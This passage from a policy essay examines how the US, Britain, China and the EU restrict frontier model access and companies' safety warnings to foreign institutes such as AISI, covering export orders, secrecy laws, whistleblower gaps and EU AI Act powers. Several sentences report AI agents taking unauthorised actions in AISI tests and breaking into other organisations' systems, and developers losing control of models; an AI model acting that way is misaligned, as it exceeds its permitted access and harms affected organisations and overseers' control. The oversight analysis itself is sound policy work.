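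The settlement also tied Anthropic more closely to its home government. The company promised to give "designated government partners" earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant ways around its safeguards. Both promises appear under a heading about partnership with the US government. Anthropic hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination, but as written it is relay notification, and Anthropic has no obligation under it to British or Japanese officials.

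### From orders to requests

Before it lifted the order, the administration had already started using a gentler method. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. CNN's Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that OpenAI agreed. Gold's source said that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

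The June order looked like punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. The government also reportedly had no plans to put export controls on other models with similar hacking abilities. The GPT-5.6 request suggests that officials were also worried about hacking tools in general, since they had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI. They did treat the two companies differently, though, sending OpenAI a request and Anthropic an order after it had reportedly refused a request.

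On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order creating a formal but voluntary scheme in which companies would show new models to the US government 30 days before wider release. The period was reportedly 90 days until lobbyists got it shortened, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the US government would see the models before any other trusted partner and that the threshold for including a model is classified. Foreign governments therefore cannot tell which models the scheme covers.

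The order also promised that the scheme would not become a licensing regime. But *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that when OpenAI announced its restricted release, its executives said the voluntary framework did not exist yet, even though the company was cooperating with the process.

In July CNBC reported that the White House had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, through a programme called Gold Eagle. The companies had previously made that choice themselves. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and the White House called participation voluntary. An official said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration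 Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. That may have been true in law, but both companies had just watched the government take two models off the market in an evening, and they must have found its requests harder to refuse after that.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September. AISI had not tested it. The *Financial Times* first reported this the following week, adding that comparable American organisations had received the model and that it was the first major model kept from AISI before launch. According to Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026), Anthropic's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to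 more partners at home and abroad.

For an ordinary product, this would have delayed British testing by a few weeks at most, because AISI could have signed up as a customer after the launch. It could still have done some testing then, though only on the public version, with safeguards meant to hide the model's most dangerous abilities. But Mythos 5.1 never went on general sale, so AISI could examine it only if Anthropic provided it.

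OpenAI acted differently that same week, giving AISI its GPT-6 Astra model before releasing it on 3 September, even though it had classed the model's hacking ability as "critical". So either no general ban was in force at the start of the month or OpenAI ignored one. In Europe, ENISA began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but had no access to Mythos 5.1.

The British government avoided complaining in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic, pointed to the Astra test, and said the risks "do not stop at national borders". Privately, according to the *Financial Times*, officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist and aligning themselves with the Trump administration. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) wrote that they feared only Washington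 would get to review the most advanced AI.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a worrying precedent and noted that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart, so skipping it means a weaker check for everyone. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought it was only the beginning. He argued that Washington sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a network of institutes relying on early access to American models can look to Washington like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If McBride is right, the problem would outlast any particular dispute and apply to foreign warnings as well as foreign tests.

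On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the cybersecurity office, the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

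A senior administration official gave Politico the repair-first argument as the American explanation. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, also quotes the official's blunter reason, "they're American companies", and the claim that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra three weeks earlier. Perhaps American testers had finished with Astra first, or perhaps the policy was newer than the official implied.

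In effect, the White House was asking for a head start. The purpose was reasonable, but the request as reported had no deadline. It would last until the Americans finished their review, and only they would know when they had finished.

Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request so far, since it had kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. But the company has never explained its decision. The model came out more than three weeks before anyone reported a request, and Anthropic may have been following government advice that applied only to Mythos 5.1, or being careful after June. The evidence shows only that Anthropic withheld a model from an ally's testers while coordinating its release with Washington, and no legal order is known to have required it.

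What OpenAI did about Sol and Luna is less clear. It declined to comment, as did Anthropic.

### How the request ended

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had dropped the request. American developers could again give AISI models before release "without running afoul" of the administration, according to *The Straits Times*' version of the story. The *Telegraph* report came 17 days after Politico's and 40 days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1.

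There is little evidence about why the restriction ended. The *Telegraph* credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). That account needs some caution because it flatters a British minister the day before a major speech, and British officials are its most likely source. Reuters instead treated the reversal as part of a softer American approach to AI safety, two days after the president's AI task force had demanded incident reports from developers. The request may also have expired on its own terms because the Americans had finished their review, without anyone in Washington having to change their mind.

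If lobbying worked, Britain can try it again with the next powerful model, but if the review simply ended, Britain can expect another delay. The White House did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, and it is unclear whether AISI has since received Mythos 5.1.

The reversal allowed AISI to be given access again, but it did not entitle the institute to access, and British law gives it no power to demand a model. Narayan's speech on 12 October was to warn that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. The amendments announced with it would require British companies that run critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches, but would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1.

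### Blocked tests and blocked warnings

There is no sign in either episode that a company had a warning for a foreign government and Washington stopped it. The June order restricted the use of two models but did not forbid Anthropic to talk about them, and the company published its objections the same day, including the exact time the letter arrived. As far as the reports show, the September request concerned handing over models and left Anthropic free to tell AISI what Mythos 5.1 could do. Neither measure imposed the silence that the hypothetical official wants.

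The episodes could also have happened without anyone acting in bad faith. The officials who sent the June letter had a report from Amazon, and they may have misjudged it without wanting the model for themselves. Most governments in Washington's position would want to secure their own networks before sharing a hacking tool. Both restrictions also ended within weeks, which counts in the administration's favour.

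Blocking tests can still keep a foreign government ignorant of a danger. A warning covers only what the developer has noticed and decided to report, while testers can also find what the developer missed or would rather not mention. In August AISI found agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions during its own laboratory tests. Withholding the model removes this check, so there is no report for anyone to suppress.

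The real disputes lasted 18 and 40 days, which is quick for diplomacy but would be too slow in the invented case, where the government silenced the company in two days. Publicity probably helped shorten them, since Anthropic announced the June order itself and newspapers exposed the September one. A government that wanted to hide a capability would avoid that publicity by choosing a model unknown to the press.

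The most discouraging fact for parallel notification is that the companies needed so little pressure to withhold models. If a developer will withhold a model from an ally because its own government prefers that, it may well withhold a one-page warning for the same reason. According to RUSI, refusal is difficult because each company negotiates with the government alone, without a shared standard to point to, and a company that has just been labelled a supply-chain risk has little leverage. Government contracts also reward companies that cooperate. RUSI argues that a common rule would not remove the pressure but would give companies a better basis for resisting it.

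The University of Surrey suggests that governments negotiate guarantees of access and stop relying on commercial contracts. Britain could ask for a fixed limit on any American head start, so that AISI would receive a model after, say, 30 days even if the American review was incomplete. A captured government might break such an agreement, but Britain would know something was wrong if the model had not arrived by the 31st day.

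AI developers could also promise in advance to go to court if a government ordered them to cut off foreign testers. Microsoft made a similar promise to reassure European customers after Trump's tariff announcements in 2025, saying it would challenge any government order to suspend its services there. Such a promise from an AI developer would have been useful in June, when there was an order with a doubtful legal basis, but not in September, when there was no order to challenge.

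## Secrecy laws, gag orders and legal protection for reporting abroad

Washington's restrictions in 2026 kept foreign testers from accessing American models but left the companies free to describe what those models could do. A government that wanted to stop companies from sharing this information would have to use other laws. Legislators mostly wrote these with spies, defence contractors and telephone companies in mind, so it is often unclear how they would apply to an AI developer with an alarming test result.

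| Country | Instrument | What it covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Classification | Information the government owns, produces, commissions or controls | Loss of security clearance; prosecution under other laws |
| United States | Espionage Act | Closely held information about national defence | Up to 10 years in prison; up to life, or death in a few cases, for giving it to a foreign government |
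| United States | Atomic Energy Act | Data on nuclear weapons, whoever produces it | Up to 10 years, or life if the sender means to harm the United States or help another country |
| United States | Economic Espionage Act | Trade secrets taken to benefit a foreign government | Up to 15 years and a $5 million fine for an individual |
| United States | Secrecy terms in Pentagon contracts | Unclassified information about the contracted work | Loss of the contract, and possibly of future ones |
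| Britain | Technical capability notice | The notice's existence and contents | Court injunction; up to two years in prison for defying it |
| China | 2021 rules on software flaws | Flaws that are not yet public | Fines and suspension of business |
| China | Criminal law on state secrets | State secrets or "intelligence" supplied abroad | Usually five to ten years in prison, more in serious cases |

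### American secrecy laws

American officials cannot simply declare a private company's test result secret. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. It also forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. In the invented case, the company ran its own test on its own computers, so the order would not at first cover the result.

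If the American testing center repeated a company's test, the government could classify the center's report. The company's earlier result would still belong to the company, but employees with security clearances would be nervous about telling foreigners something that now also appeared in a classified document. A developer that intends to warn foreign governments would therefore do better to send the warning before its own country's testing center checks the result.

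Nuclear weapons are an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, data on their design is secret as soon as anyone produces it, even a private citizen working alone. A working warhead design produced by a model would presumably be secret too. Reporting only that the model could produce such a design would be less risky, though this is legally untested.

The Espionage Act of 1917 covers information relating to national defence, whether or not it is classified. Courts have read "national defence" broadly, though they have generally required that the government kept the information closely guarded. The Act's harshest part punishes anyone who gives such information to a foreign government with intent, or reason to believe, that it will injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. A warning to the British government is meant to benefit a foreign nation, and the Supreme Court held in *Gorin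 v. United States* (1941) that the law does not distinguish between friendly and hostile countries.

A company would still have good defences. The government had not been guarding the result, and the court in *Gorin* also held that a conviction requires bad faith. Prosecutors have mostly used the Act against people who passed on government secrets. But these defences would do little to reassure an executive who has an hour to decide and could face ten years in prison.

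The US government has no general power to order a company to keep quiet about its own product, and American courts are very reluctant to let officials stop speech in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

Contracts avoid this difficulty because the company has agreed to stay silent. A standard clause in Pentagon contracts forbids a contractor to release even unclassified information about the contract, or any related programme, without written approval, unless the information is already public or comes from certain basic research. If the company in the invented case supplied its models to the military, the official could argue that the clause covered the hacking result. The company might disagree, but it would risk its government business. For a company with large defence contracts, the threat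 of losing that business is probably more effective than the Espionage Act, and the official could make it without going to court.

### Britain's secret notice to Apple

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, ministers can send a communications company a technical capability notice, which requires it to be able to hand over users' data when officials have a warrant. The company needs a minister's permission to reveal that the notice exists.

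The Home Office sent Apple such a notice in January 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The notice covered iCloud data belonging to users anywhere in the world, including those who had turned on Advanced Data Protection, a setting under which Apple has no key to the data. Apple withdrew the setting from Britain rather than comply, and appealed to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which held a day-long secret hearing in March.

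The US government learned of the notice only because somebody leaked it to *The Washington Post*. Wyden and Biggs (2025), a Democratic senator and a Republican congressman, asked the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, whether British gag orders had an exception for telling the US government. Gabbard replied (ODNI, 2025) that neither Britain nor Apple had told her about the reported order before the press did. She understood that British law allowed a gag order that would stop Apple, an American company, from raising its concerns even with her.

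US officials reacted angrily. Gabbard said that forcing Apple to build such access would be a "clear and egregious violation" of Americans' privacy. She asked the CIA, the NSA and other agencies for information, and had lawyers examine whether Britain had broken its data-sharing agreement with the United States. Padilla and Lofgren, two Democrats in Congress, asked the Justice Department the same question. President Trump compared the order to something one hears about in China.

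In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' data, according to Value the Markets' *Gabbard says UK scraps demand for Apple to give backdoor access*. By early October the Home Office had reportedly issued a new order limited to British users, and the tribunal dismissed Apple's appeal with both sides' agreement. Apple filed another complaint in July 2026 over the narrower order, according to CyberInsider's *Apple challenges new UK demand to access encrypted iCloud data* (2026).

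Britain gave way because of a leak followed by months of pressure from its most important ally. No government could have applied pressure without the leak, and few others could have applied as much. The Act would not cover the hypothetical case, because its notices concern access to communications, but a legislature could copy the Act's secrecy provision into a law on AI.

### China's rules on software flaws

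To stop a company from reporting a discovery abroad, the American and British governments would mostly have to act after the company had made it. China's rules on software flaws, in force since September 2021, already determine whom companies may tell. A company that makes networked products must report a flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Nobody may give details of an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. If a Chinese developer's model found an undisclosed flaw in Windows, the developer could tell Microsoft but not Britain's AISI.

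A company can be penalised even for a foreign report that the law permits. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used in a vast number of computer systems, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The following month, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. The suspension was mild, but other companies will have noticed that it followed a decision to report abroad first.

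A minimal warning about an AI model would arguably fall outside these rules because it does not identify any flaw. Few Chinese companies would want to test that argument, because the criminal law on supplying state secrets or "intelligence" to foreigners is vague and carries much heavier penalties.

### Orders come too late for warnings already sent

In 1979 the US government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked the article for six months. Then a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case.

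An order could likewise forbid a company from sending an AI warning, but it could not undo a warning already sent. Officials could still punish the sender and forbid the company from answering questions or handing over test records. The first message therefore has to contain enough information for the recipients to act on.

A discretionary report gives the government more time to intervene than one required by a standing duty. Somebody has to suggest sending it, lawyers have to consider the Espionage Act, and a cautious lawyer may well call the government to ask whether it objects. In the hypothetical case, the official needed only two days to intervene. Under a standing duty, the lawyers finish their work long before the test, and the safety team sends the notice as soon as a result crosses the agreed threshold. An executive who wants to withhold the notice has to break a rule and may have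 to explain this to a foreign regulator.

A standing duty to notify also puts the sender in a better legal position, because bad faith is harder to show when the sender followed a published procedure that applied to every model. The company could have its testing software send the notice automatically, although a captured government could order the company to switch the software off before the next test.

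### Could a government forbid the duty itself?

A captured government could try to weaken or remove the duty to notify other governments before it is needed. If the duty is only a company's promise, a private request may be enough, given how little pressure it took to restrict access to models in 2026.

If the duty to notify comes from foreign law, the home government can forbid companies to obey that law. A French law of 1968 bars companies from giving foreign authorities technical or commercial information if this could harm France's security or essential economic interests. Offenders face up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000. The law could expose a French AI developer to prosecution for warning the British government. But companies facing conflicting laws tend to obey the one they fear more, and France has rarely enforced this one. In the *Aérospatiale* case of 1987, the US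 Supreme Court also held that the French law did not stop American courts from ordering French companies to produce evidence.

Most executives of American developers would fear the US government more than the EU. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, but American prosecutors could put its executives in prison. If Congress banned all notices to foreign governments and prosecutors enforced the ban, American developers would probably stop sending them.

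But Congress would have to pass the ban openly and defend it in court as a restriction on speech. The president could try to act alone, perhaps with confidential export-control letters like the one Anthropic received in June, but the export rules generally do not cover information that a company has made public. A developer forbidden to write to AISI in confidence might therefore have a stronger legal position if it posted the same one-page notice on its website. Hostile governments would read it too, which gives American officials a reason to allow confidential notices.

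The worst case is a ban that companies may not disclose, as with Apple's notice. Wyden (2025) tried to find out which companies had received British orders. Apple and Google each replied that the law would bar them from disclosing one, while Meta denied having received an order to weaken its encryption. Because a company under no order can say so, a refusal to answer suggests that there is one, but only weakly, since some companies refuse as a matter of policy.

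A developer could publish a statement each quarter saying that no government had restricted its foreign warnings, and leave it out if that stopped being true. The omission would be a stronger hint of a restriction than silence alone. Courts might not allow this. In 2023 a US appeals court ruled that the FBI could stop Twitter from publishing the exact number of national security requests it had received. A government could also argue that leaving out the statement was a forbidden disclosure.

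### Employees who report abroad

An employee might report the test result even if the company stays silent. If the company in the invented case were American and one of its engineers sent AISI a short description of the result, the engineer would have almost no legal protection.

American law protects whistleblowers only if they report particular kinds of wrongdoing to particular people. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in their paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud, and that another law protects employees of federal contractors. California's SB 53, which comes closest to the engineer's situation, protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company. None of these laws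 mentions reporting to a foreign government.

The engineer might also be accused of revealing trade secrets. Since 2016, American law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official in order to report a suspected violation of law, but this does not cover disclosure to a British official. Because AISI is part of a foreign government, a hostile prosecutor might even charge the engineer under the Economic Espionage Act, though it would be difficult to present a one-page safety warning as theft.

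The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill with sponsors from both parties, would stop companies from punishing current and former AI employees and contractors who report a security lapse or an "AI violation" to Congress, the attorney general, "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", or a responsible person in the company. The Senate sent the bill to committee in May 2025 and had taken no further action on it by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

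The bill does not say whether the agency must be American. The engineer's lawyer could argue that the EU's AI Office is a regulatory agency, though this would be harder to argue for AISI, which does not regulate anyone. The argument would probably fail for both, because in *Small v. United States* (2005) the Supreme Court interpreted "convicted in any court" in a gun law to mean any American court.

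The bill has two other weaknesses for the engineer. It protects only "lawful" acts, so a valid secrecy order would remove the protection. It also defines an "AI violation" as either a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. The company in the invented case broke no law, and its lawyers would say that obeying the government was an appropriate response. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response, partly because they give employers a defence.

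An engineer who won would get the job back with double the lost pay. But the engineer would first have to complain to the secretary of labor, who serves in the president's cabinet, and could sue only if the secretary had not decided within 180 days. A captured government could therefore reject the complaint or delay a decision for six months.

Outside evaluators would be even worse off under the bill. Gitau and colleagues point out that many work for organisations that have an agreement with the developer, so they are neither its employees nor its contractors. Gitau and colleagues recommend covering anyone whose written agreement gives them access to an unreleased model. They also recommend protecting reports to state regulators, and to the public if other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Protecting public reports could help the engineer, who might then be safer telling a newspaper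 than telling AISI.

European law is more generous, but only within Europe. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects workers, contractors and job applicants who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and the AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of its own rules. Reports to EU bodies such as the AI Office are covered. The directive also protects public disclosure if the danger to the public is imminent or the authorities may be colluding with the company.

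The EU's whistleblower directive would still leave gaps in the engineer's protection. A capability found in a laboratory usually breaches no EU rule, as long as the company has met its duties to report and manage risk. The directive does not cover classified information. It also offers little to someone working in San Francisco, because a European court would struggle to make an American company reinstate an American employee. A colleague in the company's Dublin office would be far better protected, but would have to report to an EU body or an authority in an EU country, because the directive does not treat a British institute as an official recipient.

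### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, first reported on 1 October 2026, shows how exposed employees can be when they talk to outsiders, even American ones. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to audit it. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

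OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face attack. The company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). It reportedly suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, 2026).

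The three researchers fired by OpenAI deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they gave different accounts of why they were fired. Korbak said OpenAI told Korbak orally that the reason was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company cited access to an executive's email, which it had granted for recruiting and Wang had asked IT staff to remove. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they said they feared the company might use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access.

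OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The company may have found three separate breaches of sensible rules, or it may have looked for reasons to remove people whose outside contacts it disliked. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared and with whom, and to ask it to promise not to fire people who share safety information.

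Nobody has accused the three of reporting to a foreign government, but the Senate bill would still not clearly have protected them, because METR and Redwood are neither government agencies nor part of Congress. An employee who saw someone authorised to talk to METR lose their job would have to be very brave to write to AISI without authorisation.

### Two cases in which secrecy gave way

Governments have sometimes changed secrecy rules that got in the way of safety or oversight. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and technology with military uses. In 2013 its members added controls on hacking tools and the technology for developing them. Security researchers protested that anyone who sent details of a flaw to a software maker abroad might need an export licence. The US Commerce Department's proposed version of the rules in 2015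 met so much opposition that American negotiators went back to ask for changes.

In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed that its controls on technology would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They defined vulnerability disclosure as reporting a flaw to the people responsible for repairing it or coordinating the repair, so that they can resolve it. The exemption therefore depends on the recipient and the purpose. The same technical details need no licence if they go to the software maker for repair, but may need one if they go to a customer who wants to break into computers.

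Members had good reason to agree, because slow repairs hurt all of them and none of them gave up a valuable secret. A government that wants to keep a hacking model for itself has something to lose, so its position is closer to China's in a dispute over company accounts.

For more than a decade, China cited sovereignty and state secrets in refusing to let American inspectors see the working papers of Chinese audit firms whose clients sold shares in the United States. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove a company from American exchanges if inspectors could not examine its auditor for three years running, which threatened well over a hundred companies. In August 2022 China signed an agreement to allow inspections. American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, chose which audits to examine and saw complete papers. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits,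 so the secrecy had been hiding real problems.

China gave way because refusing had become expensive. But two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave commercial reasons, though many observers suspected that Beijing didn't want inspectors to see the companies' papers.

### What an exemption for AI warnings would have to state

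The Wassenaar exemption would not cover most AI warnings, because a dangerous capability is not a flaw in a product and AISI is not responsible for repairing anything. An equivalent for AI would need its own definitions and would have to override more than export controls.

| Point | Vulnerability disclosure, 2017 | Warning of a dangerous AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Anyone | Developers, outside evaluators and their employees |
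| Information | A software flaw, including technical details | The fields of a minimal warning, the general method of the test and a list of what the sender has withheld |
| Recipient | Whoever must repair the flaw or coordinate the repair | Any body on a published list that includes the home government |
| Laws it overrides | Export controls on technology for hacking tools | Export controls, contract secrecy terms, trade-secret law and criminal secrecy laws, each by name |
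| Permission | No licence, though officials may check compliance | None, though officials may check compliance |
| Later orders | Not covered | No penalty for a warning sent before an order; only a judge may hold one back, for a few days, and must tell the recipients about the hold |

The information row would cause the most argument, because spies could use an exemption that covered anything called a warning. An employee could attach a model's weights to a safety notice and claim immunity. The exemption should therefore exclude weights, code for exploiting flaws and instructions for making weapons. Test records could go into escrow under a separate rule.

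The exemption would also have to name the laws it overrides. A general phrase such as "notwithstanding any other law" might be enough for a judge, but a company lawyer with an hour to decide needs to see the Espionage Act named. Congress is unlikely to name it unless the exemption defines "warning" narrowly.

In the hypothetical case, an exemption like this would have let the company write to foreign governments on the first day, and the official's order two days later would have come too late to stop it. If the company had waited, the official would have had to go to a judge, and the recipients would have learned that a warning existed.

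A captured government that controlled the legislature could repeal the exemption. Other countries could discourage this by refusing to admit new models from any country that repealed it, much as Congress threatened Chinese companies with removal from American exchanges. A government that valued the capability more than its companies' foreign sales might repeal it anyway.

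## What a foreign government can do with a warning

Suppose the company in the invented case sends its one-page warning to Brussels, London and Singapore on the day it finds the capability, two days before the official's order. Officials in all three places now know that an unreleased model can break into most networks. The table lists their possible responses, from mildest to most forceful.

| Response | EU | Britain | In the invented case |
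|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | The AI Office can demand answers, with fines for refusing | AISI can ask, and the developer can refuse | Useful for two days; after that the company may go quiet |
| Test the model | The AI Office can demand access | AISI can test what a developer offers | Legally doubtful for the EU; out of reach for Britain once the official objects |
| Strengthen defences | ENISA and national agencies can advise | The National Cyber Security Centre can advise | Works at once |
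| Tell other states | Possible under confidentiality agreements | Possible, unless the file contains a partner's intelligence | Works at once |
| Publish | Possible without confidential details | Possible if ministers agree | Works, at a diplomatic price |
| Restrict sale | The Commission can hold back, withdraw or recall a model | No specific power over AI models | Useless, because the model is not on sale |
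| Impose penalties | The Commission can fine the developer | No specific power over AI models | Doubtful |

Forceful responses help least in this case. A regulator's power over a foreign company comes mostly from controlling the company's access to customers. The official has already told the company not to release the model, so if the EU threatened to keep it off the European market, it would be threatening an outcome the official wants.

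### What the EU can demand

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The consolidated text of 27 July includes those amendments and keeps the powers over general-purpose models that the AI Office gained in August.

The AI Office normally starts by asking questions, and it can require a developer to supply documents and information by a deadline (European Commission, *Article 91*). It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most powerful models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, according to a Euronews report cited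 in Constantin's (2026) *AI must remain under human direction*.

After the hypothetical warning, the office could ask the company who has access to the model and whether any government has requested access. The European Commission can fine a company for an incorrect or misleading answer, so a careful company under a gag order would refuse to answer rather than lie, and the office would learn from the refusal that something was wrong.

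If the answers are insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself. It must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit, and any request for access must give reasons and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt such a test. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

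*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to request access to source code, model weights and the servers that host the model, up to everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the testers do. That would help if the home government were captured, because the company would have no such logs to hand over.

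After testing, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*). These are formally requests, but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). In an urgent case, the Commission can order a company to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it sees an apparent breach of the Act. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

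The European Commission's AI Office is short of people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Enforcement has also been slow. Three months after the attack on Hugging Face, the known measures against OpenAI were still requests for information. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post and urged the office to use its powers more actively.

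### Expertise without legal power

Britain's AISI has more technical staff than the AI Office's entire safety side, and long experience testing American models. Its testers could probably judge how large an advance the invented company was reporting, but they could not insist on seeing the model. When a company or Washington has withheld a model, British ministers have preferred to lobby quietly, as they did in September.

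The European Commission could draw on some of that expertise, since it may appoint independent experts to test models on its behalf. British and American researchers already sit on the Scientific Panel. However, the Commission must take into account any contract between an expert and the developer in the previous 12 months. This would count against an evaluator such as METR, which knows the models well partly because developers have given it access to them.

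Smaller institutes lack Britain's experience and the EU's powers. IAPS suggested in 2024 that institutes share some test results so that those without access to a model could still learn about its risks. But it also expected governments to withhold results that touched on national security, and thought that methods for testing national security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose countries already share intelligence. Six of the network's ten members, including Japan, Kenya and Singapore, are outside the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Such an institute could pass the hypothetical warning to its national cybersecurity agency, but would have trouble judging whether it was true.

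### Models that stay inside the developer or its government

It is unsettled whether the AI Act covers a model that only its developer uses. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments. The Act's duties apply once a company places a model on the market. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as on the market once the company builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A company whose engineers use an unreleased model every day as a coding agent has arguably done this. The Act might also apply if a foreign developer's staff in Dublin use the system or its output.

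However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before release, and models that companies build and use solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks these exemptions are unlikely to exclude all internal use from the Act, but calls the question open.

The European Commission has made statements that support each side. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it took the view that the exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. In *Scope and objectives*, it tells the public that research, development and prototyping before release are outside the Act. The two statements are consistent if the Act exempts testing but not everyday use by staff. On that reading, the Act would not yet cover the invented model, because the company had only just finished testing it when the official gave the order.

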